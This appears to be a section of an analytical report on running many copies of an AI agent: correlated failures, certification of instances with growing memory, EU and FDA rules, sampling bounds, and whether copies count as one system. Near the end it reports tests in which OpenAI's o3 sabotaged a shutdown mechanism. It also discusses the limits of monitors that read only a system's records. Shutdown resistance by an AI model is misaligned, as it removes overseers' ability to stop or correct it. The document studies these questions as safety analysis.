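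On most days, only a few customers write dates this way. If the retailer advertises in a country where everyone does, many instances could give wrong answers on the same morning. Copies fail together when they share a flaw and receive inputs that trigger it at about the same time.

### How much the number of failures varies

Take a larger fleet of *N* instances, each of which fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if instance *i* fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. Each *Xᵢ* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If every pair of instances has correlation *r*, each pair has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders:

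Var(Σ *Xᵢ*) = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With 10,000 instances and *p* = 1%, the expected number of failures is 100 a day, whatever the correlation *r*. The standard deviation is about 10 if *r* = 0 and about 315 if *r* = 0.1. At *r* = 0.1, the fleet's failure rate varies as much from day to day as the failure rate of ten independent instances would.

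Exact copies don't have to have a correlation of 1, because each one samples its tokens separately. Let *Q* be the probability that an instance fails given what happens that day. If only the day's events link the instances, then

*r* = Var(*Q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If the risk of failure is 1% every day, *Q* is constant and *r* is 0, even though the copies are equivalent. If the model always fails on some days and never on others, *r* is 1.

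Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same correlation. Both rows of this table average about 100 failures and have a correlation of about 0.1.

| Frequency of bad days | Failures on a bad day | Failures on other days |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 11 | 1,090 | 0 |
| One day in 1,000 | 10,000 | 90 |

So an operator who has measured *p* and *r* still doesn't know how bad the worst day could be. A few months of records might not include a day when the whole fleet fails.

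### One copy as a check on another

Suppose the retailer has a second copy review each answer, and each copy gets 1% of cases wrong. The probability that both fail on the same case is

*P*(both fail) = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Cases in which both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

If each copy fails on 1% of cases, even a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes two copies eleven times as likely to fail together as independent copies would be. How much a third copy helps depends on why the failures are correlated. If 9% of cases are hard and each copy independently fails on 11% of those, a third copy cuts the number of cases where every copy fails from 11 to about 1 per 10,000. If all copies fail on the same one case in 1,000 and their other failures are independent, a third copy cuts that number only from 11 to 10.

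Reviewing an answer differs from writing one, so a writer's and a reviewer's errors may be less correlated than those of two writers. Pang's code reviewers, which never saw the original discussion, regularly found options that the first agent had missed. But if the writer and reviewer both read "04/03" as 3 April, the reviewer will probably approve the wrong deadline. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the order date with the limit wouldn't share that flaw.

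The retailer could instead have two copies answer separately and send every disagreement to a person. When both copies are wrong, this catches the error only if their answers differ, and copies often make the same mistake. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time, gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and gives a different wrong answer 10% of the time. Two copies are both wrong in 0.6² = 36% of cases. They give the same wrong answer in 0.5² + 0.1² = 26% of cases, so they agree about 72% of the time when both are wrong.

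### Different models with similar errors

A second opinion from a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, they did so in 60% of those cases. Chance alone would give 33% if a question had three equally tempting wrong options.

The agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. A retailer that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection than it expects. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option can be closer to the truth than the others, which can lead the better models to choose it.

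This measure covers only cases in which both models fail, so it shows whether they fail in the same way but not how often they fail together. It is therefore different from the *r* in the formulas above. Two models that rarely fail on the same question could still agree every time they both fail.

The same kind of experience can also make different models less safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested eleven models, and ten became much less safe when given histories in which shortcuts had been rated well. Using one of those ten to review another would therefore have given little protection.

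*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extends the question to open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer. It reports that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models also write strikingly similar responses. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time fall into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They examined the time metaphors with several methods, including clustering and labeling what each response compares time to, and every method contradicted the two-cluster description. They also object that the original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will seem similar when compared with a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave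 open whether the hivemind effect is real. Even if it is, similar metaphors are weak evidence that models will misread the same refund policy.

### The monoculture argument

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy everyone's crops if all the farmers plant the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even if no disaster occurs and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

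In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter, who puts the excellent one first 60% of the time, or with a shared algorithm, which does so 70% of the time. With either method, the excellent applicant is otherwise equally likely to come second or third. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

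| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 44% if both used their own recruiters. If the algorithm ranks her third, neither firm will hire her, while two recruiters judging separately would give her two chances.

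The argument holds only if the firms compete for the same applicants, their recruiters make separate errors, and the algorithm isn't too much better than the recruiters. In this example, the firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it ranks the excellent applicant first more than 76% of the time.

The loss may also be small. It is about 3% in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It doesn't settle whether the same is true in other kinds of market.

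The retailer's instances share couriers rather than competing for applicants. If all 10,000 instances in a large fleet rank the courier Arrow first, Arrow may run out of vans on a busy day, even though each booking is sensible by itself.

### A defect in every Waymo

Thousands of Waymo's robotaxis run the same driving software, though they aren't agents built on language models. In 2025, Waymo filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about cars that drove past stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

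Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars counted as defective because they ran this software, although most had probably never been seen making the error, since Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

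Because the cars share software, Waymo was also able to update every affected car quickly, between 5 and 17 November 2025. But an inadequate update leaves the fault in every car. The regulator has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It has not yet determined why the incidents continued. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

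Failures from a shared defect can cluster in time and place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones, again with an estimated 100% defective. Waymo's account gives dates for 13 incidents in April and May 2026. Five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Unrelated failures would almost never cluster like this, so several cars with the same flaw probably came upon the same road closures.

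Waymo had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June, but according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), 11 more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US while it worked on a remedy. None of the vehicles could take over the freeway trips because they all had the defect.

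Copies can also cause problems together when each one behaves as designed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, sometimes requesting confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

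A fleet of customer-service instances could overload its human staff in the same way. Suppose each of 10,000 instances has a 1% chance of needing a person in any given hour. If the requests were independent, a staff able to handle 130 an hour would almost always be enough. On the more frequent kind of bad day in the table above, that staff would get 1,090 requests an hour.

### Whether different histories help

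Different histories help when some copies learn to avoid the shared flaw. Suppose customers have corrected half the instances about dates, and each of those instances has written a note reminding itself to ask which date the customer means. When the advertisement goes out, about half as many instances fail, and those with the note can catch the others' mistakes. The retailer could prevent more failures by copying the note into every instance, which would also make the instances more alike.

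Histories can also lower the correlation without making the fleet any safer. For example, in a fleet of 10,000 instances with *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.1, each instance might also pick up bad habits of its own that make it fail another 1% of the time, independently of the rest.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each instance | 1% | 2% |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 315 | 312 |
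| Both of two copies fail, per 10,000 cases | 11 | 14 |

The correlation halves because the new failures are unrelated, but the old shared failures remain. A second copy now misses about 7% of the first one's mistakes instead of 11%, but there are twice as many mistakes, so slightly more get past both copies. The fleet's bad days are also at least as bad as before. An operator should therefore track how often copies fail together as well as the correlation.

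Some evidence suggests that differences in text can make copies less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises the measured diversity of responses, and the personality files on Moltbook changed how much agents wrote and how often they disagreed. But those experiments measured style, and copies that differ in style may still make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same date.

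Other results suggest that copies with separate histories still have much in common. In *mini-psych-agent*, memory changed behaviour in much the same way in every run, though copies that do very different work might be less alike. None of these experiments tests whether copies of one model fail on different inputs after they have had different experiences. The retailer could test this by giving forks of its instances the same difficult questions on the first day and again after a month, and counting how often two of them fail on the same question.

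Divergence makes it harder to find which copies have a defect. When Waymo found the school-bus defect, it could identify the affected cars from their software version and driverless capability. A retailer whose instances have written their own rules would have to examine each instance's memory or test each one separately. At 1,000 trials per instance, testing a hundred instances would take 100,000 trials, compared with 1,000 for a fleet whose instances are still equivalent.

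Operators can get some of the protection of diversity without this drawback by releasing updates in stages, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix. If only 5% of instances receive a new version at first, a flaw it introduces can affect only those instances while the operator watches for problems. The operator knows which instances differ and can return them to the old version. Staging doesn't protect against a flaw that both versions share.

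If instances keep memories, even a perfect update to the weights may not undo all the damage. The new model reads "04/03" correctly, but instance 17 may already have noted that a customer's refund period ends on 3 May, when it ended on 3 April. Unless the retailer finds and fixes every such note in a hundred folders, the new model will keep using the wrong dates.

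## What a certificate covers when instances change

A certificate that names only the model would stay true after the developer fixed the date-reading flaw, even if instance 17's old notes still led it to give customers wrong deadlines.

### Four things a certificate can name

An inspector could certify the model, the model with its configuration, one instance at a particular time, or a process that controls how instances change. The table uses the five parts of an instance's state: weights *W*, configuration *C*, memory *M*, tools *T* and context *X*.

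| The certificate names | What it fixes | What can change without ending it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | *W* | Instructions, tools, memory, context |
| The model with its configuration | *W* and *C* | Memory, the data behind the tools, context |
| One instance at one time | All five parts | Nothing |
| A process of controlled change | The rules for changing the parts | Anything the rules allow |

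A certificate for a model covers more copies than a narrower certificate would, but it guarantees less about each one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. The paper is about vehicles and robots, but the same applies to an instance with a tool for issuing refunds.

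A certificate for the model and its configuration would describe all hundred of the retailer's instances at eight in the morning, when their memories are empty. By evening, it would describe only a fresh copy, which may no longer exist. A certificate for one instance at one time would be exact only until the next customer's message changed the context. In practice, such a certificate would have to name the saved files that new sessions start from.

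Certifying a process means making a claim about every state that the rules allow an instance to reach. If *R* is the set of those states and ε the highest acceptable failure rate, the claim is

*P*(failure in state *s*) ≤ ε for every *s* in *R*

This would be the most useful certificate for a fleet that learns, but it is also the hardest to justify because *R* includes memories that no instance has written yet.

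### Approving a type and approving an aircraft

Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design separately from each individual aircraft. The manufacturer obtains a *type certificate* for the design. Each aircraft also needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. In the United States, a standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed expiry date, but it stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. An owner needs approval to alter the aircraft's design. If the approved design turns out to be unsafe, the regulator can order every owner to correct it.

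For the retailer, the weights and configuration would be like an aircraft type, and instances 17 and 62 would be like two aircraft of that type. Both instances could match the approved design, with every file the operator wrote still in place, but instance 62 could fail its inspection because of what it has learned.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for maintenance. Engineers know roughly how fast cracks grow in a wing, so they can inspect it before a crack becomes dangerous. Nobody has a comparable inspection schedule for memory, where one bad note can suddenly change an instance's behaviour.

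Regulators have so far mostly avoided approving aircraft systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, separately from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory fits neither description well, because its behaviour can change even though its model is frozen.

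### What counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product rules on *high-risk* systems. According to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary customer-service agent mainly has to meet transparency rules, but it becomes high-risk if it takes part in credit decisions. Suppose the retailer builds a system whose instances decide which customers may pay in instalments.

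Before using such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometrics currently involves an outside assessor, so the retailer would assess its own credit system.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification*. It is a change after the system enters the market or service that meets two conditions:

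- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company continues to use it. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces this rule along with an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

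Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. For example, an instance that refuses credit to people from one district collects no records of anyone there repaying a loan, and the missing records might lead it to keep refusing. This loop works like instance 62's refund loop, but its consequences are more serious.

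These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The same regulation clarifies a grace period that applies to a type of system as a whole. If at least one unit of a high-risk system was lawfully in service before the deadline, the provider may keep adding units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

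This could matter a great deal for agents. If the retailer's credit system enters service in November 2027, an instance started from the same files in 2029 would also benefit from the exemption. By then, its memory might contain lessons that no assessor has examined. Under the text, the exemption depends on whether the design changes significantly, and a design that includes a growing memory arguably stays the same as the memory grows.

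### A larger memory and the same weights

Suppose one credit instance has written 4,000 notes after six months. Its weights and configuration haven't changed, but it now refuses more self-employed applicants. The Act only partly settles its status.

| Question | What the text provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system changed? | An AI system may show "adaptiveness after deployment" | Whether notes belong to the system or to its input |
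| Does the system continue to learn? | Learning means "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" | Whether this includes learning through text |
| Did the provider determine the change in advance? | The documentation must cover changes to the system and its performance | Whether describing how memory works is enough |
| Which system needs a new assessment? | The modified one | Whether one changed instance affects the status of the rest |

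Nannini and colleagues count the accumulation of memory as adaptiveness. The definition of learning in the second row, from the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, doesn't mention weights, so it also fits an agent that handles applications differently because of its notes. A provider could reply that the notes are data that an unchanged system processes, like new rows in a customer database. That argument is weaker for a note such as "be careful with self-employed applicants", because it works as an instruction.

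If memory counts as learning, whether the exception applies depends on what it means to determine a change in advance. The reference to performance suggests that the provider must set limits on how much results may change, as well as stating that instances will keep notes and consult them. If the retailer could qualify just by putting that statement in its documentation, the exception would cover any behaviour that the notes might produce.

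Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* for the European Commission's research centre. They know of no technique for bounding in advance how much fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They suggest either measuring the change in behaviour directly or estimating it from quantities such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning. The second method would fail for the credit instance, which has had no fine-tuning, so the estimate would be zero however much its decisions had changed.

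A provider could commit to enforcing a limit on how far instances diverge, instead of predicting how far they will. The retailer's documentation might allow memory to grow as long as an instance's decisions on a fixed set of test applications stay within a stated distance of a fresh copy's. The retailer would withdraw any instance that exceeds the limit. This seems to be the best way to use the exception, but it isn't clear from the text that an authority would accept it.

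The recital also sets a lower threshold for a new assessment than the article does. It covers any change that *may* affect compliance, while the article, which is the binding text, covers only changes that do. Almost any note about credit may affect compliance, so the recital's version would make new assessments far more frequent.

As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes during operation, according to Nannini and colleagues. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. An agent whose drift is traceable might still meet them, for instance if its operator keeps every version of its memory and can show which notes influenced a decision.

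### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes along with the device. In its guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, first finalised for AI in 2024, the agency asks the maker to describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the approved plan don't need a new submission.

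Under the guidance, a manufacturer should also state whether a modification will be the same on every device or differ between devices, for example by clinical site or patient. Suppose a company sells software that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

With a uniform update, the company retrains the model, tests the new version and sends it to every clinic, so one set of tests applies to every copy. With local updates, each clinic's copy adapts to that clinic's patients, so a hundred clinics have a hundred versions. The company has to explain in the plan how it will test each one and what happens to a version that fails.

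A growing memory resembles an automatic local update. One clinic's instance might note that bruising is routine among patients on a certain drug and start ranking those patients' messages lower. But the guidance mainly covers modifications to models, such as retraining, and leaves unclear whether a note an agent writes for itself counts as a modification of the device. If it does, an open-ended memory would be hard to include in a plan, since the agency expects planned changes to be specific enough to test.

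The company could change every copy in the same way by collecting notes from all clinics, having clinicians review them, and releasing one approved memory for everyone. It would then have only one version to test, but would lose some of the adaptation to local patients that memory was meant to provide.

### What 300 passes show about 30,000 instances

An operator that can't test every instance can test a random sample. Suppose a share *f* of a large fleet would fail a safety check. The chance that *n* randomly chosen instances all pass is

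(1 − *f*)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound, the operator finds the *f* at which this chance is 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. In a fleet of 30,000, about as many agents as Anthropic had running at once in August 2026, up to about 300 instances could still fail. Larger samples lower the bound, but ruling out the last few failing instances requires testing most of the fleet.

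| Instances tested, all passing | Failing instances still possible among 30,000 |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 88 |
| 3,000 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 7 |

The bound holds even if the instances aren't independent and share weights, customers and mistakes, because the calculation relies only on randomly choosing which instances to test. If the operator instead tests whichever instances are idle at night, the bound may be wrong, since idle instances have probably had less experience.

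The calculation also assumes that a failing instance always fails its check. If the check catches only half of the failing instances, the bound doubles to about 2%. When failures are rare, a thorough check takes about 1,000 trials per instance, so checking 300 instances takes about 300,000 trials.

A plan with fewer trials would give each of the 300 instances a single trial. If all 300 trials succeed, the fleet's average failure rate is below about 1% with the same confidence. But this result can't distinguish a fleet in which every instance fails 1% of the time from one in which 1% of instances fail every time.

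### Instances with rare histories

Suppose 150 of the 30,000 instances (0.5%) had their memories rewritten when a provider replaced the model that manages those memories. A random sample of 300 would contain 1.5 of them on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none, so it could easily miss them even if all 150 were dangerous.

The operator can use *stratified sampling*, dividing the fleet into groups and sampling each one separately. If 29 randomly chosen members of the unusual group all pass, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of that group would fail. This takes 29 extra checks. If the operator sampled randomly from the whole fleet instead, they would have to test about 5,800 instances to expect 29 from this group.

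A group of instances is useful if its members' histories could plausibly have changed them in a particular way. An operator might group instances by age, memory size, customer type, or whether they have edited their own instructions. Forks of one instance could also form a group, because they all inherit the same notes.

Using too many groups leaves few checks for each. If the operator divides 300 checks equally among ten groups, each group gets 30, and the bound for a single group is about 9.5%. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold together, each rises to about 16%. A sensible approach is therefore to keep the random sample for the whole fleet and add extra checks for a few groups that cause concern. The random sample also offers some protection against a dangerous history that nobody thought to define as a group.

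### How quickly the bound goes out of date

The sample describes the fleet on the day of the test. Suppose each passing instance then has a daily chance *h* of changing into a failing one, and that failing instances stay that way. If the share was at most *f*₀ on the day of the test, the expected share after *t* days is at most

1 − (1 − *f*₀)(1 − *h*)ᵗ

| Days since the test | *h* = 0.1% a day | *h* = 1% a day |
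|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| 90 | 9.5% | 59.9% |

The first sample provides no information about *h*, so the operator can't use it to work out how long its result stays valid. The operator could estimate *h* by testing the same 300 instances again after a month. If all of them still pass, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of passing instances change in a month.

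Suppose the operator has good evidence that *h* is no more than 0.1% a day and wants the failing share to stay below 2%. Starting from 1%, it has about ten days before it needs a new sample. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use similar reasoning to space checks within a long task. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and an unchecked stretch must be entirely correct with probability at least τ, the longest stretch is

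*L* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this is 13 steps.

Both calculations assume a steady rate of change. But a misleading entry in a shared database could change the whole fleet in one morning, no matter how recent the last sample was.

### Freezing, resetting and retesting

The simplest remedy is to *freeze* instances by giving them no lasting memory. A certificate for the model and its configuration then covers every new session, except for changes in the tools and their data. But frozen instances lose the benefit of what they would have learned. In SEABENCH, agents that could update themselves had a task completion rate about 11 percentage points higher than their frozen counterparts.

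*Periodic resets* limit how long a change can last. If each instance has a 1% daily chance of a harmful change, a weekly reset keeps the share of changed instances to about 7%, and a nightly one keeps it to 1%. But a nightly reset also erases what the instance has learned about its customers, which leaves little benefit in giving it a memory. Resets require a clean starting state, and a saved summary may already contain the harmful change.

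*Versioned memory* keeps each earlier state, so a certificate can name the exact version the inspector tested. The operator can let an instance write new notes into a draft, test the draft, and put it into use only if it passes. Testing a separate draft for each of the retailer's hundred instances would take a hundred times as many trials as testing one reviewed memory for the whole fleet.

*Retest triggers* focus testing on instances that may have changed. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend repeating the evaluation periodically or after certain events. Under their framework, a declaration of assurance depends on this continuing work. For the retailer, triggers could include a new model version, a new tool, an edit to the personality file or a cluster of complaints.

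Changes to memory are harder to use as a trigger for retesting. If every new note triggers a retest, an instance that handles 50 orders a day may need testing daily. Retesting after every 500 notes would be manageable, but the one note that led instance 62 to give refunds too freely could go untested for days. The operator could also use a program to flag notes that grant permission or remove a condition. This would catch obvious cases but miss harmless-looking notes that matter only in combination.

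Measured drift is a more direct trigger. If a fresh copy fails 1% of the test tasks, an instance that has drifted by at most 0.02 fails at most 3% of them. The operator has to leave a margin for measurement error, and the limit applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

### Permission that expires or can be withdrawn

Two proposals from 2026 would replace lasting approval with permission for a particular deployment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes one of them, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). ADAS describes a deployment by its model, data, possible actions, human involvement, control mechanisms and intended use, then scores it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability.

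A deployment passes only if every score reaches the threshold for its field and jurisdiction, so excellent record-keeping can't make up for a missing off switch. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach the threshold. The certificate is a signed digital file with an expiry date, and an authority can revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the law or evidence of drift.

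The scoring rule needs fixing before anyone could use it. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires it to be *at least* as high as a threshold. Read literally, this would reward dangerous systems, so the scale presumably runs the other way. The certificate also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code used to check whether anyone has altered the evidence. A matching hash proves that the test report is the original, but not that instance 62 still behaves as it did when the inspector wrote the report.

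Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a three-layer scheme for robots. One layer tests the model, another evaluates the complete system, and the last authorises operation. Each authorisation covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so permission to carry goods in a warehouse doesn't extend to a care home.

ARC also limits a robot's autonomy, on a scale from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or set limits), according to how the robot learns.

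| How the robot learns | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|
| Frozen | A4 |
| Updates that need approval | A4 |
| Learning at its own site | A3 |
| Learning from the whole fleet | A2, unless each site approves the updates |

Authorisation is provisional at first. To earn full status at level A3 in an institution such as a care home, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, among other conditions. If the robot later fails to meet the conditions, the system suspends its status and lowers its autonomy by one level without waiting for a human decision. A near miss also leads to automatic suspension, and harm to a vulnerable person leads to revocation.

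The 400 hours provide limited evidence of a robot's true intervention rate. The limit allows one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot whose true rate is almost five times the limit still has a 5% chance of needing no more than one. A robot exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of failing because it needs two or more. Eide and Holt say they haven't validated these thresholds empirically. They work for Wybe Labs, which develops two of the scheme's three layers.

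For the retailer, giving each instance its own 400 hours of supervision would take 40,000 hours. Forking one instance that has already passed would take far less, and the fork is equivalent to the original at the moment of copying. But a permit that names one individual wouldn't automatically transfer to its copy, and the evidence about the original would apply less to the fork with each new customer.

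### What tests and records cannot certify

Several results from 2026 limit what any such scheme can prove, but they rest on strong assumptions and are easy to overinterpret.

Li and colleagues consider a monitor that can read everything in a system's own record, including inputs, outputs and logs, but nothing else. If two possible histories leave identical records and the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, the monitor must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't prevent this error.

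Suppose instance 62 has a note saying that a manager allowed refunds without a receipt. The record might look the same whether the message came from a manager or from a customer pretending to be one. If it does, someone has to ask the manager to find out. This limit applies only if both histories are possible and the certificate has to be right every time. A monitor could still be right in most cases, and a system that verified the sender's identity would leave different records for the two histories.

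In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that can run any computation and rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether its safety will survive the next change. Only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

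The argument builds on Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science that rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. The theorem still allows proofs about a particular program that engineers designed to be easy to check. For example, an inspector can verify that the refund tool rejects amounts above $100 without understanding instance 62's memory. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions work but thinks they make the system less general.

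He also argues that for any limited testing scheme that accepts correct evidence, some sequence of changes would pass every test while the system remained unsafe. The argument doesn't indicate how likely an ordinary instance is to follow such a sequence.

Statistical tests have a related limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a test that ends with a permanent certificate cannot limit failures caused by a change that begins afterwards, but that continued monitoring can if it includes the power to revoke the certificate.

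None of these results invalidates the sampling bound, which applies to a single day, can be wrong one time in twenty, and doesn't cover any particular instance. A certificate that combined it with a hard limit could state that on 1 October no more than 1% of the fleet would have failed the refund test, with 95% confidence, and that no instance can pay out more than $100 at a time through the refund tool. If the operator also had good evidence that at most 0.1% of instances change for the worse each day, it could extend the first statement to 11 October by raising its limit to 2%. The second statement would hold until someone changed the tool.

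## Whether the copies are one system or many

If instance 62 fails the refund test, the retailer can withdraw that instance alone, or withdraw all hundred because they run on the same weights. The right response depends partly on whether the copies are one system or many, and there is a reasonable argument for each answer.

### The argument for one system

1. All the copies run on the same weights.
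2. The weights fix a copy's dispositions, meaning what it would do in each possible situation.
3. Copies with the same dispositions are one system.

The first premise is false for instances that retrain their own weights. A defender of the argument can limit its conclusion to copies that still share a weights file, which covers most fleets today.

The second premise is harder to defend, because the same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and a malicious character in another. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for an individual partly for this reason. A defender can reply that dispositions are conditional. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and instances 17 and 62 would behave alike if they received the same text, including the same notes. That is true, but the retailer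 needs to know how instance 62 behaves when given its own notes.

Two kettles from one production line are a counterexample to the third premise, because they have the same dispositions and are still two kettles. The defender can reply that kettles are separate objects, while two instances may run on the same chips at the same moment. But two shops can share a warehouse and still be two shops. Similarly, each instance has its own files, and the retailer can delete one set without affecting the other.

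### The argument for many systems

1. Each copy has its own memory, goals and causal history.
2. What happens to one copy does not directly change the others.
3. Copies that are separate in these ways are separate agents.

One objection to the first premise is that a hundred instances with the same instructions seem to have the same goal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls a goal *indexical* if it counts as achieved only when the agent achieves it itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If instance 17 aims only for customers to get help, any copy can achieve its goal. But if it aims to help them itself, each copy has a different goal, even though their instructions are identical.

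There is a little evidence about which kind of goal models have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when their prompt stated that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the prompt also stated that the model would never run again, and that warning alone might have increased resistance.

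The second premise is false of fleets that share a library of lessons or retrain on pooled records. A defender can reply that colleagues also learn from each other and remain separate people. This reply weakens as the copies share more. If the retailer merged all hundred instances' memories every night and gave each instance the result, their histories would differ by only one day's work.

As for the third premise, a person can lose memories and change goals without becoming someone else, so differences of this kind don't prove that there are two agents. The defender can answer that a person has these states one after another, while instances 17 and 62 have theirs at the same time and act on them separately. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what makes something a single agent.

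### Conversations and personas

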